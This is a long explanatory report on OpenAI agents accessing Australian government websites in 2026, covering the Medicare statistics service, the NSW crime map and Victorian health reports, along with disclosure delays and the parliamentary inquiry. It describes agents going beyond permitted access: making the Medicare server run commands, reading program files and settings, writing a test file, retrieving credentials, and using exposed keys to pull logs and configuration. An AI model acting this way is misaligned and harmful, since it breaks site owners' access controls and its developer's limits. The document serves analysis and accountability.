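# OpenAI's apology to the Australian Parliament over its agents' access to government websites

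## The agents, the people involved and the order of events

In June 2026, while OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was training and testing AI agents, the agents entered Australian government websites to look for statistics. Nobody had directed them to get past any restriction. OpenAI discovered the access in August and began notifying agencies in September. It then apologised in writing, and later in person before a committee of the Australian Parliament. *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the written apology, acknowledges that OpenAI's models accessed the sites "in ways they were not authorised to".

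The case that drew the most attention involved Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the federal agency that runs Medicare, has a website called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes totals and averages but no individual records. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an agent assigned to research medical spending got into the service and retrieved both public and non-public data. Non-public data is not necessarily personal, and OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of the model accessing patients' records, personal information or credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that a system accepts as proof of permission).

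The agents accessed other sites besides Medicare. OpenAI identified four agencies in its apology, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026). A week later, the count was five or more federal and state websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

The June incursion into a statistics website made headlines around the world partly because an AI agent was responsible. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes it as "the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website". There may be other cases that no developer has looked for. OpenAI found this one while searching its own records, and its chief strategy officer later agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered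 it without the company's email.

The delay in informing officials made matters worse. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that officials learned of the access almost three months after it happened (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). Australians were already wary of AI before anyone outside OpenAI knew that one of its agents had accessed a Medicare website. In an August survey by JWS Research, 44 per cent saw AI as a risk and only 17 per cent as an opportunity (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

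### What the agents were doing

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A simple chatbot asked about Australian spending on knee scans answers in one go, while an agent can search for the figures, open a government page, fill in a form, download a table, write a short program to add up a column, and try somewhere else if a page denies it access. Nobody has to approve the steps in between. In Information Age's timeline of the June events, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency, and then went to the Medicare service.

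The agents did this research inside OpenAI, and no customer had asked for it. OpenAI later searched its records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". In a training run, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts the model according to how well it does. In an evaluation, a model attempts tasks so that the developer can measure its performance, and the model is not changed. Evaluations often use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. In July, OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while running a benchmark, according to iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face*.

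Suppose an agent is asked to find how often doctors billed Medicare for a certain scan in a given year, and the developer's software checks only the final number. Suppose the agent gets that number by bypassing an access control, which is any mechanism, such as a login or a block, that restricts who can reach data or functions. A training run would reward the bypass along with the answer, making the agent more likely to bypass controls again. An evaluation would record a correct answer and leave the model unchanged. The website's owner would see no difference between the two, because the requests reach the same server in both cases.

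It would therefore be useful to know which kind of session produced the Medicare access, but the press accounts disagree. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it happened during training. Pearlman reports that the company said the Australian breaches happened during evaluation. OpenAI's phrase for the June events as a group, "internal training and evaluation", is consistent with both accounts.

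Developers connect unfinished models to the web mainly because they sell agents that do research online. A model that has never handled a search page or a badly built government form will handle them poorly, and its developer will have no way of measuring how poorly. The alternative is to give the model cached content, which means stored copies of web pages. These are safer, since an agent cannot enter anyone's server through them, but many statistics services build each table on request, so there is no finished page to copy. The developer has to choose between live access and cached content when it builds its research environment, the computing set-up in which it trains and evaluates its agents.

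The Medicare agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI uses only internally, without the safeguards of its public products. Those safeguards usually include training to refuse harmful requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring that can cut off misuse. Developers often leave some of them off an experimental model. They may not have built them yet, or they may want to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. The missing safeguards help to explain why nothing stopped the agent, but they do not explain why it bypassed an access control in the first place, since a lack of oversight does not by itself give a reason to do so. OpenAI classifies incidents like this one as "misalignment", which Information Age explains as AI systems taking actions that their human users did not intend.

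### OpenAI and its business in Australia

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and public face, declined to appear before the Australian Parliament. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, flew from the United States and appeared instead. Pearlman thought Kwon was senior enough to show that OpenAI took the matter seriously, but that Altman would have drawn far more coverage.

OpenAI had much at stake in Australia when it had to explain what its agents had been doing inside government websites. It had opened its first Australian office, in Sydney, nine months earlier, in December 2025, when Australia was among its top ten markets for paid subscribers, according to Mediaweek's *OpenAI expands to Sydney despite company's 'code red' call*. That month OpenAI (2025) also launched a national programme called OpenAI for Australia. The programme included a scheme for start-ups and AI training for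 more than 1.2 million workers and small businesses, with the Commonwealth Bank and the retail groups Coles and Wesfarmers as training partners. Its largest element was a memorandum of understanding with NEXTDC, an Australian data centre company, to plan and develop a large AI computing campus at Eastern Creek in Sydney. OpenAI said it intended to be an early customer of the site, which would have the capacity for "sensitive and mission-critical workloads across government". The memorandum was a statement of intent, and much still depended on Australian goodwill.

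### The government and the joint committee

Anthony Albanese, who leads the Labor government that OpenAI had kept waiting, made the Medicare access public in New York, where he was attending the United Nations General Assembly. The summary of Associated Press' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) describes him as "extremely concerned". But after the written apology he described OpenAI as constructive and open in its dealings with the government, Xinhua reported, and he continued to talk about the benefits of AI for growth, health and science.

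The Australian government already had plans for AI before it heard about the incident. *From patchwork to playbook*, a law firm's briefing from August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026), listed a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department, mandatory standards, and legislation due in early 2027. The incident gave the government a vivid example to support those plans.

Kwon apologised to the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary committee with members from both the House of Representatives and the Senate. Parliament set it up to investigate one subject and report on it. The opposition Coalition proposed the committee, the government agreed to support it, and both Houses voted for it on 20 August 2026. Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) announced it for the Coalition in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that AI poses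 "moral, strategic and economic challenges" to the country. Its very broad remit covers national security, productivity and living standards, the adequacy of existing laws, control over Australian data, and the use of Australian creative work to train AI models.

OpenAI's agents played no part in the decision to set it up, because no Australian official knew of the Medicare access when Parliament voted, although OpenAI's security team had documented it internally by then. Written submissions closed on 14 September, ten days before the public heard about the access. A petition on the campaign site GetUp had already objected that the deadline left little more than 16 working days to address 14 terms of reference, and that Labor and the Coalition dominated a committee with a single independent member, Kate Chaney.

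Jo Briskey, the Labor MP who chairs the committee, called the Medicare access "utterly unacceptable" at the hearing. The committee can take evidence, publish it and make recommendations, but it cannot fine a company or order it to change how it trains its models. Australian parliamentary committees ordinarily have the power to summon witnesses and call for documents, and Parliament can punish a refusal as contempt, but a summons has little practical force against an executive in California. Altman declined to appear, and Kwon came voluntarily. Staff in Sydney are easier to reach but may not have the answers, since the local team's first job, according to Technology Decisions' *OpenAI opens Australian office*, was to help customers and partners use OpenAI's products.

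The committee's leverage over AI companies comes mainly from its influence over the government, whose permission they want. On 12 October, only six days after hearing from Kwon, it sent Albanese its early advice, which Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) summarised. It recommended requiring companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. That condition matters more to OpenAI, which plans a computing campus in Sydney, than a difficult hearing does. But this is only advice. The committee's final report made more than 40 recommendations, and none was law when Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* covered it on 24 November.

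### The order of events

Dates from here on are Australian. Eastern Australia is 17 hours ahead of California in June, so one event can have two dates. The agent entered the Medicare service at around four or five in the morning of 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Many accounts use the earlier date, and so did Albanese, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI's written apology is dated 28 September, though it was already 29 September in Australia. The times of the Medicare access and of OpenAI's email come from Information Age's timeline, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that a minister released in November.

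- 19 June: An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service.
- July: OpenAI models breach Hugging Face, which leads the company to search its past runs.
- 12 August: By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the Medicare access internally.
- 20 August: Both Houses of Parliament vote to set up the joint committee.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia about the access.
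- 24 September: News of Albanese's disclosure in New York reaches Australia.
- 29 September: OpenAI publishes its written apology.
- 6 October: Kwon apologises to the joint committee at a hearing in Sydney.
- 10 November: The government accepts all 18 recommendations of a review of AI-related cyber risks, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).
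- 24 November: Dynamic Business reports on the joint committee's final report.

The email came 83 days after the access. OpenAI had the incident on record for at least the last 29 of those days without telling Services Australia.

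## The Medicare statistics service

Anyone with a browser can use the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service to see what the government spends on different kinds of health care. Visitors choose a medical service or medicine, a period and a few other details, and the server totals the matching payments in a table or chart. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) lists researchers and journalists among the intended users and says they can download data anonymously. Albanese called the service "public-facing" and said it holds non-sensitive information, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the official transcript of his remarks in New York. EconoTimes misleadingly calls it a "restricted" portal.

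Besides the tables, the server holds the program files that produce them, the settings those programs use, and folders for temporary results. Visitors have no reason to see these other files. The tables contain aggregate statistics, and nobody objects to an agent reading them. The dispute over the June access is about how much of the rest the agent reached, and whether it had to get past any barrier to do so.

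### A question about skin medicines

OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it gives its models research questions from a large collection, which covers many subjects and imitates the detailed questions users might ask. OpenAI expects the models to answer from published statistics.

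A human researcher would decide which products count as skin medicines, add up what the government paid for them in each community, and divide by the number of people living there. The arithmetic is easy, but the spending figures may not be public at that level of detail. Statistics agencies often publish health spending by state and withhold figures for small places, where a few prescriptions could identify patients. OpenAI said only that the model "had difficulty obtaining that information", so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, the correct answer was that nobody had published the number.

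After its failed attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent turned to the Medicare service. According to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, Albanese told reporters that the agent tried different techniques to reach its goal. One of them worked. OpenAI later wrote in an email to Services Australia that its model could get the server to "carry out instructions" sent through the page where the public requests reports. ABC News obtained the email, and Information Age quotes it. The model did not need a private account or password to do this.

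A reporting service normally treats whatever a visitor types or selects as data. If the visitor asks for 2025, the program uses 2025 as the year and otherwise runs as its programmers wrote it. Some programs fail to check their input, and a visitor who enters a command in place of a year can get the server to execute it. The email's wording does not establish that the Medicare service had this particular flaw, but it describes the same result, in which an outsider gives the server commands instead of choosing from the options offered.

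Once it could do this, the agent read parts of the service's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. According to OpenAI's apology, it also looked through source code and technical information about the system. A human intruder who writes a test file on someone else's server is usually checking how much control they have. The agent may have been doing the same, or it may have been looking for somewhere to put its results. OpenAI says the agent did all of this as part of its original search for spending figures. The passages Gibson quotes do not show whether it found them.

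### Four accounts of the access

Nobody was watching when this happened, so every account of it was reconstructed afterwards, and the accounts differ. Coker reported that Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, thought the main lesson was how long both OpenAI and the government had taken to detect it.

OpenAI gave its first account privately, in the email of 10 September. Albanese gave his on 24 September. The next day the cyber security news site The Record published Alexander Martin's *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (2026), which reports what he found in old copies of the website's code. OpenAI gave a second, fuller account in its written apology of 29 September. The table below uses the email as Information Age quotes it, the apology as Gibson reproduces it, and Albanese's remarks from the transcript and press reports.

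| | OpenAI's email, 10 September | Albanese, 24 September | Alexander Martin, 25 September | OpenAI's apology, 29 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks met | None described; the agent needed no account or password | Blocks refused the agent repeatedly until it found a way around them | Perhaps none, because the site sent visitors to an entry point without a login | None described; the model had "difficulty" and then found a way to gain non-public access |
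| Commands run | The agent could make the server carry out instructions | Technique not described | None needed to get in | The model ran commands |
| Files read | Parts of program files and settings, and a list of files | Public and non-public files | A public script may already have revealed the file names | Internal files, source code and aggregate statistics |
| Files written | A small test file | Files on an internal server | Perhaps chart images that the site produced routinely | Files, with no number or description |
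| Credentials | No evidence that the model accessed any | No claim reported | None needed to get in | The model retrieved credentials |

These accounts are less independent than the columns make them look. Two of them come from OpenAI. Albanese spoke a fortnight after OpenAI had offered to brief Services Australia and provide supporting evidence, so some of what he knew may also have come from OpenAI. Where he and the company agree, their accounts are not two separate observations. Only Alexander Martin worked from material that neither of them had supplied, and that material was about the website and contained no trace of the agent.

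The table also leaves out what OpenAI first told the public. According to Novaknown, the company's statement when Albanese disclosed the access mentioned aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Novaknown therefore treated Albanese's claim about written files as an allegation that OpenAI's published account did not support. But OpenAI had told Services Australia about the test file two weeks earlier. It had also told the agency that its model could make the server carry out instructions, which is far more serious than a list of file names. For five days, people outside government had only OpenAI's less complete public account and the statements of Albanese, who would not describe the technique.

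A smaller discrepancy is that the email mentions one test file, while Albanese and the apology both refer to "files". This could be loose wording, or OpenAI could have found more files when it went back through its records.

### The credentials

OpenAI contradicted itself about whether the model had accessed credentials. It wrote in the email that its review had found no evidence of such access. Less than three weeks later, in the apology, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved from Services Australia.

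Careless paraphrase in the press does not seem to have caused this contradiction. Gibson evidently copied the list from the apology, since it still has OpenAI's own "we" in an aside about why its models do research. iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* also puts the word in quotation marks. Stanciuc did reword the passage and made it stronger, writing that the model "stole" the "login credentials", while OpenAI's list mentions neither theft nor logins.

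OpenAI probably learned more between the two dates. Finding no evidence of something does not rule it out, and OpenAI was still searching its records. In late September, a spokesperson said the whole review would take months, Alexander Martin reported. According to the email, the model read some of the service's settings, which is where programs commonly keep their database passwords. Someone who reread the same records more carefully could have found a password in material that the first reader had classed as settings and passed over.

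Another possibility is that OpenAI used "credentials" in two senses. In the email, the word comes straight after patient-level records and personal information, so it might refer to people's own passwords. In the apology, it clearly covers more than that. The entry for the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, for example, describes credentials that a public crime map supplies for requests from a visitor's browser. Similar credentials from the Medicare service would have given the agent very little, but a database password would have given it access to whatever that database contained. OpenAI's list does not specify which kind the agent retrieved, or whether the agent used it.

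iTnews suggested that the credentials might explain the government's alarm. That would make sense of a reaction that had puzzled some security specialists, who could not see why a prime minister would announce the loss of file names and spending totals from New York. It is only a suggestion, though, and it depends on officials having known about the credentials by 24 September. The email that OpenAI had sent them said the opposite.

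### The guest entrance

Alexander Martin's study started from a social media post. Its author had used public material to work out how the agent might have got in, and concluded that the agent had found an entry point open to guests. The post had more than 60,000 views by the morning of 25 September, and Australian security researchers who doubted Albanese's version had shared it widely. Martin checked the post against copies of the website in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. He concluded that the post had, if anything, understated the case, because the site's own code sent visitors to the guest entrance.

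According to those copies, the statistics service had no login for more than a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also switched on guest access, which signs in any visitor automatically. A short script on the site chose the guest address for visitors using the statistics section of the live website, and the ordinary address in all other cases. Everyone who came for Medicare figures would therefore have gone in as a guest, and an agent that did the same would have been following the site's directions.

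Martin had similarly ordinary explanations for two of Albanese's other claims. The same script showed how the server arranged its internal folders, and may have published in full the "internal file names" that Albanese had mentioned, in which case a visitor could have learned them without intruding. As for the written files, since at least 2018 the service had drawn each chart as an image, put the date in the image's name and saved it in a temporary folder. On this explanation, an agent that requested a chart would have unintentionally caused the server to write a file, as would any person who requested one.

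Martin argued that if all this was true, the government's taskforce, a parliamentary inquiry and a possible referral to the police might be based on nothing more than a badly configured website.

The argument has merit because anyone can check the archived copies, which don't depend on OpenAI or the government. Martin also wrote "if" and "potentially" where the evidence called for them. But the copy of the script he links to dates from April 2025, more than fourteen months before the agent arrived, and Services Australia could have changed the site in between. A script of this kind also shows only where the site sent a visitor's browser, not what a particular visitor did after arriving.

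OpenAI's email covers exactly that, and it fits only part of Martin's explanation. The two are consistent on how the agent got in, since OpenAI also wrote that the agent had needed no private account or password. But OpenAI reported that its model had read portions of program files and settings, and a script that reveals file names would not reveal the files' contents. Chart images don't match the email very well either. An agent that requested a chart and then downloaded it would, strictly speaking, have created a file and read it back, but OpenAI had the agent's records when it wrote "test file", and its security team would presumably not have used that term for a chart.

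Martin's study does not explain the commands. A guest who requests tables is using the service as its designers intended, but one who makes the server carry out other instructions is not, however open guest access was. Guest access may have made this easier by letting an anonymous visitor reach the part of the system that had the weakness. Even if the site was badly configured, the agent could still have exploited it.

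Services Australia's own staff gave this reading some support. Information Age reported that on 15 September the agency's cyber security team confirmed a vulnerability, with help from penetration testing specialists, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. The team was checking a specific report about making the server carry out instructions, so that is probably the vulnerability it confirmed, though it may have meant only that guest access was unwisely left open.

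These admissions are also more credible because they went against OpenAI's interests. The company would have been better served by Martin's version of events, in which its agent had merely gone where a government website sent it. Martin's detailed questions about the technique, the blocks and the written files gave OpenAI a chance to endorse that version, but it replied that it had nothing to add to its earlier statement. A few days later it published an account that made its agent look considerably worse. OpenAI had already made the essential admission in the email, which it wrote before the public knew about the matter, so a wish to appear contrite before the approaching parliamentary hearing would not fully explain its account.

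Martin's article appeared before the apology, so he could not have taken it into account. He did not treat OpenAI's agents as harmless, since he reported in the same article that researchers had linked OpenAI to agents that used genuine attack techniques on other websites in May and June.

Albanese did not specify what the blocks were, and Services Australia did not respond to Martin's request for comment. Guests can normally request ordinary tables, so if the site repeatedly refused the agent, as Albanese described, the agent was probably asking for something else. It may have requested files that were not available to guests, or run into a limit on automated traffic. It may also have sent badly formed queries and received error messages, which are hardly a prohibition. How the agent's conduct should be judged depends on which of these happened.

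### Whether it was a hack

The SBS News headline *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) is typical of the news coverage. Whether or not "hacked" is the right verb, "Medicare" is too broad. The agent entered a statistics website, and nobody has alleged that it entered the systems that process Australians' Medicare claims. Albanese used the terms "infiltrated" and "unauthorised access" when he opened his press conference, although Novaknown reports that he also called the incident a "hack".

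Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Alexander Martin it was "still unclear" whether this was a hack "in the normal sense of the term". He also could not see why an AI agent "reading a website" was getting so much attention when the FBI appeared to have just suffered one of the most consequential data breaches in history.

By OpenAI's account, its model ran commands on a government server through an interface meant for requesting tables, and then read the source code. A security team would probably call that a hack if a person had done it. In ordinary use, to hack a system is to make it do something its owner did not intend, by exploiting a weakness or getting around a control, whether or not a password is guessed or stolen. The word would be wrong if the agent had only come in as a guest and asked for some charts. "Reading a website"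 is not a fair description of what OpenAI says happened, though it was a sensible view on 25 September, before OpenAI gave this account. At that point the prime minister had not described the technique, OpenAI had admitted only to unintended actions, and the archived code suggested that access was open.

Some people object to the word "hacked" because it suggests malice, which is a reasonable concern. OpenAI maintains that the model was looking for spending on skin medicines throughout, and nobody, including Albanese, has offered evidence of another purpose. But one can say that the agent hacked the server without implying that anyone meant harm. The government referred the separate question of whether anyone committed an offence to its taskforce.

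The government's language was also inconsistent. Richard Marles, acting prime minister while Albanese was in New York, wanted to reassure people. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that he called the impact "relatively minor" and said the system had "not been in any way compromised". The first claim is defensible, but the second is hard to reconcile with the email Services Australia had received two weeks before, since a server that carries out a stranger's instructions is compromised on any normal understanding of the term. Albanese was more careful, and said only that there was no "broader compromise" of the agency's network. OpenAI was also careful in its apology, which states that there was "no system compromise" at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare but gives no such assurance in its entry for Services Australia.

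### Patients' records

OpenAI and the government agree that the agent did not reach individual patients' records, but they have said so with varying degrees of confidence. Compton (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* that OpenAI first said publicly that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records. In its apology, the company ruled out access to individual patient or client records when summarising the Medicare case, but later wrote only that it had found no evidence of such access "to date". Albanese told reporters in New York that no personal information was believed to be involved "at this stage", with investigations continuing. On the same day in Australia, Marles said without qualification that no individual's medical data had been accessed.

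The assurance rests on OpenAI's reading of its own records, which the company has already had to revise about credentials, and on the nature of the service, which is the better reason for confidence. The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service deals in totals, and its server does not hold patients' files, so an agent could not have read them there. But the totals are drawn from more detailed data. Whether someone in control of the reporting server could have reached that data depends on how Services Australia had connected its systems and on what the retrieved credentials gave access to. The government has not alleged that the agent went any further. On 24 September Albanese said that the available evidence pointed to no wider intrusion, and that a forensic investigation was under way with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security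 agency.

Logs could settle most of this. OpenAI's would list each step the agent took, and Services Australia's would list each request its server received, so investigators could compare the two. Neither side had released any logs when Alexander Martin wrote on 25 September. Services Australia may have seen more than the public has, because OpenAI offered it supporting evidence in the first email. The emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released in November help establish what officials knew and when, and they include confirmation that the vulnerability was real, but nobody could reconstruct the agent's session from them. Outside researchers couldn't test the live site after the story broke either, because it was offline by 25 September.

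## The New South Wales crime map and the Victorian health reports

OpenAI's agents also accessed two state government systems in June, both times using credentials that were already public. One credential came with the online crime map of the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research (BOCSAR). The other was a key to the reporting system of the Victorian Agency for Health Information, which belongs to Victoria's Department of Health.

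OpenAI's apology gives each case three or four sentences, which Gibson reproduces. They mention no commands run on a server or files written to one, so on OpenAI's account both cases were milder than the Medicare access. Early coverage lacked the details to make that distinction. The headline of Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026), published a few days before the apology, described three other government systems as "potentially compromised" without naming them.

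### The crime map

BOCSAR turns police records into crime statistics, which anyone can explore with its Crime Mapping Tool. BOCSAR's *Guide for the Crime Mapping Tool* explains how visitors can choose a suburb, postcode, council area or larger statistical region, then count incidents, victims or offenders for a type of offence. The figures go back to 1995, according to *NSW Online Crime Mapping Tool*, an entry in the Australian government's data catalogue. Visitors can narrow them by time of day, type of premises, age, gender, and whether alcohol or domestic violence was involved. There are far too many combinations to publish as finished pages, so a person who wants to know how many assaults involving alcohol took place in one suburb at night has to use the tool.

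BOCSAR's *How we work* encourages readers to prepare their own reports with the tool. The catalogue entry lists a Creative Commons licence, which allows anyone to reuse the material if they credit the source.

OpenAI wrote that its model went to the tool to research "public crime statistics". It did not say what question the model was trying to answer, though it did in the Medicare case. The model may have been looking for a figure that did not exist yet. BOCSAR releases its data a few months after the period covered, with figures to the end of June coming out in September, so an agent looking in June 2026 for figures on crime in May would have found nothing. But the model may equally have been looking for an old figure and had trouble with the menus.

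An interactive map of this kind is a small program that runs in the visitor's browser. When the visitor picks a suburb, the program requests data from the server through an API (application programming interface, a set of addresses and rules that one program uses to get data from another) and draws the result. The server may expect a credential with each request. The website has to give the browser this credential to send, so it cannot be kept secret, and anyone can read it with the browser's developer tools. It usually identifies the map rather than the visitor, and it helps the owner count requests or limit traffic.

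Press accounts differ on whether the model used credentials from the map. Stanciuc wrote that it used "login credentials embedded in a public crime map". OpenAI says the model made its requests through the public tool, "which supplies credentials for browser API requests". OpenAI does not explicitly say that the model used those credentials, but it would have little reason to mention them otherwise, so Stanciuc is probably right that it did. She added the word "login", which is misleading because it suggests that the model impersonated an account holder, whereas OpenAI describes credentials that the website gives to every visitor.

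The server sent back three kinds of material, none of which was a crime statistic:

- application configuration, which means the settings that a program runs on
- operational jobs and logs, which means the tasks that a system carries out in the background, such as loading new figures, and its records of what it has done
- website metadata, which is information about the site itself, such as a list of its pages or datasets

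The requests for metadata are easy to explain, because a programmer who meets an unfamiliar API normally begins by asking what data it holds. Requests for some settings may be equally harmless, since the map's own program needs to know which boundaries to draw. The requests for logs are harder to explain, because counting burglaries doesn't require a record of a server's background tasks, and a public map presumably has no menu for requesting one. The model had probably stopped using the map as a visitor would and was writing its own requests.

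The server should have refused them. It didn't, which suggests that the map's credential gave access to more than the map needed. Developers often make this mistake. They give a credential broad permissions because it is quicker, then check that the map works but not what else the credential can reach. Browsers need the credential, so BOCSAR can't hide it and would have to restrict it to the published statistics.

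OpenAI wrote that the model did not access individuals' crime records. The company did not describe what the logs contained. Logs can hold staff names, internal addresses and occasionally passwords, so the assurance about crime records addresses only the most serious possibility.

According to *OpenAI模型又闯祸，澳政府机构再遭入侵* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), New South Wales premier Chris Minns accepted that OpenAI was not a malicious company and had not been trying to steal secrets, but said that the AI had done it anyway. He worried that an agent might break through restrictions even after someone had told it not to. This is a reasonable worry about agents in general, but it describes the crime map case poorly. In OpenAI's account, the model met no restriction at the map, and OpenAI does not mention any instruction that the model disobeyed. Minns's remarks, as Guancha reports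 them, neither confirm nor dispute OpenAI's list of what the server returned.

### The Victorian health reports

The Victorian Agency for Health Information measures how well the state's health services perform. It surveys patients about their care and reports the results to hospitals, officials and the public. Some of these readers are entitled to more detail than others, so such a reporting system needs a way to tell them apart.

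OpenAI wrote that its agents "discovered an exposed access key" and used it to query the agency's reporting system. An access key is a long string of characters that a program sends with its request. The system looks up the key and returns only the data that key permits. It cannot detect how the sender obtained the key, so anyone who has it gets the same access.

With the key, the agents retrieved aggregate survey statistics and what OpenAI calls "reporting configuration", presumably the settings for how the system assembles its reports. The statistics would be figures such as the share of a hospital's patients who were satisfied with their treatment. OpenAI wrote that the agents did not access medical records or identifiable survey responses. That matters because survey totals can sometimes reveal information about individuals. If only three patients at a small clinic answered a question,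 a percentage reveals a good deal about each of them.

OpenAI did not disclose where the agents found the key, which affects how the agency can fix the problem. Stanciuc's phrase, a key "left in the open", could mean that it was in the code of a public web page, where it would have served the same purpose as the credential in the crime map. A new key would then be just as visible, so the agency would have to limit what the key gives access to. The phrase could also mean that the key was in a document or a piece of software that an employee put online without noticing what it contained. In that case, the agency could cancel the key and issue a new one.

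OpenAI also did not explain why it referred to "agents" in the Victorian case but to a single "model" in the New South Wales case. If several agents found the key independently, it cannot have been hard to find, and using it was not peculiar to one model.

OpenAI wrote, for this entry alone in its list of sites, that it was "unclear" how much of the material outsiders were supposed to be able to reach, and that the answer depends on the agency's access policies. One can read this as an attempt to shift some of the blame. It is also correct in that an outsider who finds a working key cannot tell from the key alone whom the agency meant to have it. But OpenAI had told the department about the access on 10 September, more than two weeks before it published the remark. It could have asked the agency about its policies in that time, and either it did not ask or it had no answer that it was willing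 to publish.

### Whether a working key gives permission

Smalley and Greig count both cases among OpenAI's "breaches". Whether they were breaches depends on whether using a key left in public is unauthorised when the system accepts it. Criminal statutes define unauthorised access in their own terms, so an answer in ordinary language would not decide a prosecution, but it does affect how much blame OpenAI deserves and what developers should teach their agents.

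The word "unauthorised" is ambiguous because either OpenAI or a website's owner could have withheld permission. OpenAI apologised because its models had accessed the websites in ways "they were not authorised to", without specifying who had not authorised them. It was more precise about Medicare, describing actions "that we had not authorised it to take". This refers to OpenAI's own permission, which the company can judge by its own rules. A website's owner decides separately whether to allow access, so OpenAI can apologise for unauthorised access in Victoria and still doubt that the Victorian agency had forbidden it. The dispute about exposed keys is also about the owner's permission.

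Those who think such access is authorised can point to how the web works. People don't ask a website's owner for permission before reading a page. The browser sends a request, and the server answers or refuses according to rules the owner has set. Visitors can see only how the server responds, not what the owner intended. If a website issues a credential and the server then accepts it, that is about as clear a sign of permission as the web can give. Requiring more would hold people responsible for wishes that nobody had expressed. It would also benefit careless organisations, because an agency that published something by mistake could accuse the first person who read it of hacking.

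The reply is that a system's acceptance of a key proves only that the key works, as a stolen password does. If acceptance were enough to authorise access, hardly any intrusion would be unauthorised, because every successful intruder has got a system to accept something. The instructions that the agent sent to the Medicare server also worked, and OpenAI does not suggest that Services Australia had agreed to those.

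I think this reply succeeds against the claim that acceptance alone is permission.

A narrower claim still stands, that an owner gives permission by deliberately giving the public a credential. BOCSAR's website gives the crime map's credential to everyone who opens the map, whereas the owner of a stolen password tried to keep it secret. The dispute therefore depends on whether the owner meant the public to have the credential, and on what the owner meant them to do with it.

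On that test, the model in New South Wales was entitled to use the credential, but probably not to take everything it obtained. BOCSAR supplies the credential so that browsers can fetch crime statistics, and the licence in the data catalogue does not cover server logs. A model that can write its own API requests can also recognise server logs and tell that they fall outside that purpose.

OpenAI wrote that the system "returned" the logs, which leaves open whether the model requested them by name. It may have requested a general list of what was available and received the logs with everything else, in which case the fault would lie mostly with the bureau's set-up. OpenAI's records of the session should show which requests the model sent and whether it identified the logs as material no visitor was supposed to see.

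The Victorian case is harder to judge without knowing where the key was. If the agency had built it into a public page so that visitors' browsers could fetch survey results, the agents used it much as any visitor would. If an employee had published it by accident, the agents had no reason to think it was theirs to use. Security researchers who find such a key are generally expected to report it, not to download data with it. The word "exposed" suggests an accident, since people seldom use it for something they meant to publish. This is weak evidence, but it makes unauthorised use the more likely interpretation.

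The agencies are still responsible for any careless handling of credentials, even though such carelessness gives nobody permission to exploit it. Agents also make these mistakes riskier. Aviv Nahum, who runs the security company Above Security, told Smalley and Greig that agents can "exploit configuration mistakes" and keep going when the obvious route is blocked. Few people who look up burglaries in their suburb open the developer tools, so a credential with excessive permissions could remain in a public map for years without consequence. An agent that tries one route after another is much more likely to discover what the credential gives access to.

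A workable rule for agents would have to let them use what a website gives to all its visitors, and make them stop when the material that comes back is plainly not meant for visitors. If a developer instead banned its agents from using any credential that nobody had issued to them, the ban would have kept the agents out of the Victorian system. Read literally, however, it would also stop them from using the crime map, because every browser that loads the map uses a credential the visitor never asked for.

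## The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and what outside researchers recorded

The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) publishes national figures on subjects such as hospitals, medicines and aged care, many of them as interactive charts. According to its *AI transparency statement*, it does this to support "evidence-based decision-making for the benefit of all Australians". An agent with a question about Australian health spending had good reason to look there, and at least one of OpenAI's agents did so before moving on to the Medicare service.

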